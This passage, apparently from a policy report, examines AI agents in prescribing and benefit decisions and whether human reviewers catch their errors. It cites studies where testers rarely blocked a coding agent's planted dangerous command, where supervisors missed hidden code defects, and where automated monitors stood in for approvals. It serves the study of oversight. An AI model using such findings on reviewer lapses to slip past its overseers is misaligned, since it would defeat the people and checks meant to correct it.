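| Independent review | A screen that shows the patient data and guideline behind each recommendation |
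| Transparency | A model card, test results for similar patients, and notice before the model changes |
| Prescribing law | A technical block on sending orders without a licensed prescriber's approval, unless the state allows it |
| Liability | Insurance that covers the AI, and no clause that shifts all responsibility to the doctor |

The first condition needs rechecking whenever the tool changes. If a vendor updated an advisory agent to read heart traces, the agent could become a device, even though the hospital's doctors would see the same screen and still make every decision.

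### A blood-pressure agent in three versions

Suppose a hospital group receives 1,000 requests a month to renew lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The drug can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so patients need occasional blood tests. At three minutes per request, a physician would spend 50 hours a month checking them.

The first version of the agent only makes recommendations. It finds a high potassium result from last month in the patient's record and advises against renewal, showing the physician the result and the guideline. This version could meet all four conditions for exclusion, so the hospital may be able to buy it without FDA authorisation. If seeing the evidence cuts each check to two minutes, the physicians save about 17 hours a month.

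The second version renews prescriptions under a protocol. The hospital's physicians might allow a 90-day renewal if the dose is unchanged, recent blood pressure and blood tests are normal, and the patient takes no new drug that interacts with lisinopril. The agent would send all other cases to a physician. Ordinary software could check most of these conditions, leaving the language model to interpret patients' messages.

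If the system passed 28% of requests to physicians, as in Utah, they would spend 14 hours a month on those requests and almost four more checking a 10% sample of the automatic renewals. They would save about 32 hours a month. But if 3% of the 720 automatic renewals needed another question first, about 22 patients a month would not be asked that question, and the sample would include only about two of them.

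This version would probably count as a device, because it acts before a clinician reviews its reasons. The hospital would also need permission under state law. Even in Utah, the hospital could not rely on Doctronic's agreement, which covers only that company and its protocol.

The third version prescribes lisinopril to people who have never taken it. It has to diagnose high blood pressure, look for causes such as kidney disease, rule out pregnancy and choose between several drugs. No earlier prescriber has made these judgments. Utah's first-prescription trial excludes drugs taken by mouth, so it would not allow this version. A developer seeking FDA authorisation would need a clinical trial that tested the diagnosis and the choice of drug, and probably followed patients long enough to detect harm.

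The hospital could buy the first version and test the second in the background. For several months, physicians would decide each request before seeing what the agent would have done. Specialists would review every disagreement and a sample of the agreements. The hospital could then let the agent renew prescriptions only for the kinds of patients where its error rate was low enough.

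## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A physician who reviews Medicare Advantage refusals protects patients only if the physician notices when the AI is wrong. The same is true of an official who adopts an AI assessment of a job applicant, and OPM warns agencies about officials who merely approve outputs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, for the same reason.

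Reviewers often miss AI errors in experiments, but the results vary widely. Paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands from a coding agent, while lung pathologists seldom adopted an AI's mistake. Reviewers seem to do better when they can work out the answer themselves, have enough time and have some indication of where to look.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement still reassures officials and the public, which makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt, and it lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

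Suppose a city is considering an AI agent for benefit claims that often misreads the payslips of people with two jobs. If no clerk reviewed its decisions, the city would have to ask whether the agent was accurate enough to use at all, but it may buy the agent if it can count on clerks to correct the errors. If the clerks miss one, the applicant loses the benefit and the clerk who signed the refusal gets the blame.

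Under Green's proposal, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that kind of decision and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. M-25-21 requires agencies to test the AI before launch, but not to show that their reviewers find its errors. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers called for the EU to require tests of whether human oversight works. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

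Green's view of reviewers is probably too sweeping. The same article mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. If the city would have bought the agent anyway, a clerk who finds 40% of the wrong refusals is better than no clerk. The review does harm if the city bought a bad agent because it was counting on the clerk. But Green is still right to demand evidence, because the city can't judge whether the agent is safe to buy until it knows how many errors its clerks find.

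### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI on professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. In 2023 it recruited 1,411 of them from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, after seeing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

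A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians.

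Yet even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, not because they had spotted its bias. An auditor who saw an override rate of 45% would probably conclude that oversight was working well.

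The professionals had no documents to check, so an official with a full résumé might do better. But in a University of Washington experiment, participants also followed biased advice from a simulated AI when they chose three of five candidates to interview, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 study of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

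The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, it averaged about 28 points on each. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the first group, not because bad advice harmed the second. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from AI errors, which matters because M-25-21 and the AI Act both rely on training.

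*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial in which a warning helped. All 72 physicians had been trained in AI and received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of which included errors in the advice. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

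The traffic light showed physicians which cases to be suspicious of, whereas general training only taught them that errors were possible. The researchers tested the two cues together, so the benchmark figure may also have contributed to the result. The physicians may have relied more on the other models than on their own judgment. Relying on those models would still help, unless all the models made the same mistake and the light stayed green.

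Several rules depend on reviewers checking the evidence behind an AI output. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

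The sources made wrong advice more persuasive. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with persuasive sources may have been harder. Still, these physicians had looked at the sources and judged them, which a busy official given a link may not do.

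Specialists did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 of those were cases where a pathologist adopted the error in a way that met the researchers' strict definition of harm. Pathologists can make the diagnosis from the sample itself, whereas a clerk who reads only an agent's summary of a benefit claim has to rely on that summary.

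Even experts sometimes accept AI errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

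*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials in which a doctor and an AI together were not automatically better than the AI alone. If reviewers do not raise average accuracy, the reasons to keep them are accountability and catching rare, serious errors that average accuracy does not reflect.

### Approving what an agent does

A person supervising an agent has a harder task than a doctor reviewing one recommendation, because the agent takes many steps and its work usually looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic programming skills supervise a coding agent through six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

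Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though they probably spent some of the extra time on repairs. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%.

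A recent failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. Reviewers of a benefits agent that is right 98% of the time would see long runs of correct cases, so they might seldom be at their most alert.

A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

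Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these actions are safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

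Anthropic used these results to justify replacing approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But independent evidence supports these results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

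Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference suggests that people think harder about a few substantial choices than about hundreds of small ones. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% figure does not measure how many errors they catch.

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of sessions in which the agent ran without approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees the more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible for a developer who watches the agent work, but hardly plausible for a supervisor responsible for thousands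 of benefit claims.

### When there are not enough reviewers

Human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, Green says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In October 2026, Agriculture Department official Rudolf Rojas called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", Will reports. Instead of having people approve agents' actions, he wants to give agents minimal privileges and let them do the work and report back, while the agency continuously monitors its networks and tools.

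Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep people in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because "you are still responsible for the consequences". He is right about responsibility, but Rojas still lacks the reviewers. Rojas's plan to give agents minimal privileges can stop an agent from wrecking a network, but an agent allowed only to decide benefit claims can still decide them wrongly.

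Suppose an agency's AI agent decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and a clerk needs six minutes to review each one. Reviewing every claim would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 eight-hour shifts. Six minutes is realistic for a quick check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state where experienced food-aid caseworkers took under five minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes to do a broader review.

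Suppose the agent refuses 2,000 claims a day and approves 8,000. It is wrong in 4% of the refusals and 1.5% of the approvals, or 80 wrong refusals and 120 wrong approvals a day. Clerks catch 40% of the errors they review, about the same rate as in the coding experiment.

| What clerks review | Shifts a day | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong approvals corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
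| Every claim | 125 | 32 of 80 | 48 of 120 | 120 |
| Refusals only | 25 | 32 of 80 | None | 168 |
| A random 5% | About 6 | About 2 of 80 | About 2 of 120 | 196 |

Reviewing only refusals protects applicants from wrong refusals as well as reviewing every decision, with a fifth of the staff. The agency could use some of the staff it saves to spend more time on each refusal. If 12 minutes per refusal raised the detection rate to 70%, clerks would correct 56 wrong refusals a day in 50 shifts. If the agency instead cut each review to seconds, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, the detection rate would probably fall close to zero.

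The table assumes that clerks never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they did this to 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions while reviewing everything, they would create 98 errors and correct 80. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences, so this is a real possibility.

The agency could direct its clerks to the claims most likely to contain errors instead of choosing claims at random. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP, the US food-aid programme, using real data on payment errors. In the simulation, an AI compares caseworkers' decisions with the documents and flags discrepancies for a reviewer. A statistical model also ranks cases by risk. Under his main assumptions, using the risk model alone costs about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags.

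The result depends on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions about reviewers. He assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on a flagged error and corrects it 80% of the time, but spends ten minutes on an unflagged part of a case and has only a 50% chance of correcting its errors. He also acknowledges that generative AI's ability to find SNAP errors is largely unproven. The AI can only compare what is on file, so it would miss a job that the applicant never mentioned.

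### What can replace an approval step

Narrow permissions can replace human approval for some actions by making it impossible for the agent to take them. If the agent cannot change a claimant's bank details, nobody has to approve such changes. But these restrictions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes confining an agent to an isolated environment as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Permissions also don't prevent mistakes in the actions the agent is allowed to take.

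Automated monitoring can replace human approval where the action itself shows that something is wrong, such as deleting a database or paying the same claim twice. Software does not tire after 50 requests, but it still makes mistakes, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Monitoring can only supplement human approval when an agent wrongly refuses a benefit, because the refusal looks like any other until someone compares it with the evidence. A second AI could make that comparison and send doubtful cases to a clerk, much like the traffic light in the physicians' trial.

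Sampling is also a supplement, because it does nothing for the 95% of applicants outside the sample. But if the reviewers are good at catching errors, it shows the agency how often the agent is wrong. In the example, clerks would find about four errors in 500 claims and might report an error rate of 0.8%, when the true rate is 2%. Sampled claims therefore need slower and more thorough checks than claims get in ordinary review. For SNAP's quality control, state auditors already re-examine the files of randomly chosen households and interview them again. If the sample showed that the agent almost never erred on one type of claim, the agency would have a good reason to stop requiring human approval for that type.

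Appeals can replace approval only for decisions that are easy to reverse and do little harm in the meantime. For other decisions, appeals can only supplement approval, and they correct few errors if few people use them. If one in ten of the 80 wrongly refused applicants appealed and won, the agency would correct eight refusals a day, compared with 32 under quick review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither reviewing outputs nor testing in advance reliably catches agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. That may be right for an agent managing a power grid, but supervising an agent that processes 10,000 benefit claims a day would take even more staff than approving each result.

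An approval step therefore remains hard to replace for refusals that deprive someone of income, housing or treatment. The agency can use Anthropic's method to test whether its own approval step works. It could add 20 refusals it knows to be wrong to the 2,000 its clerks review each day, and block the letters for those 20 from going out. This would take two hours of clerks' time a day. After 20 working days, the agency would have 400 results, enough to estimate the share of wrong refusals that clerks catch to within about five percentage points.
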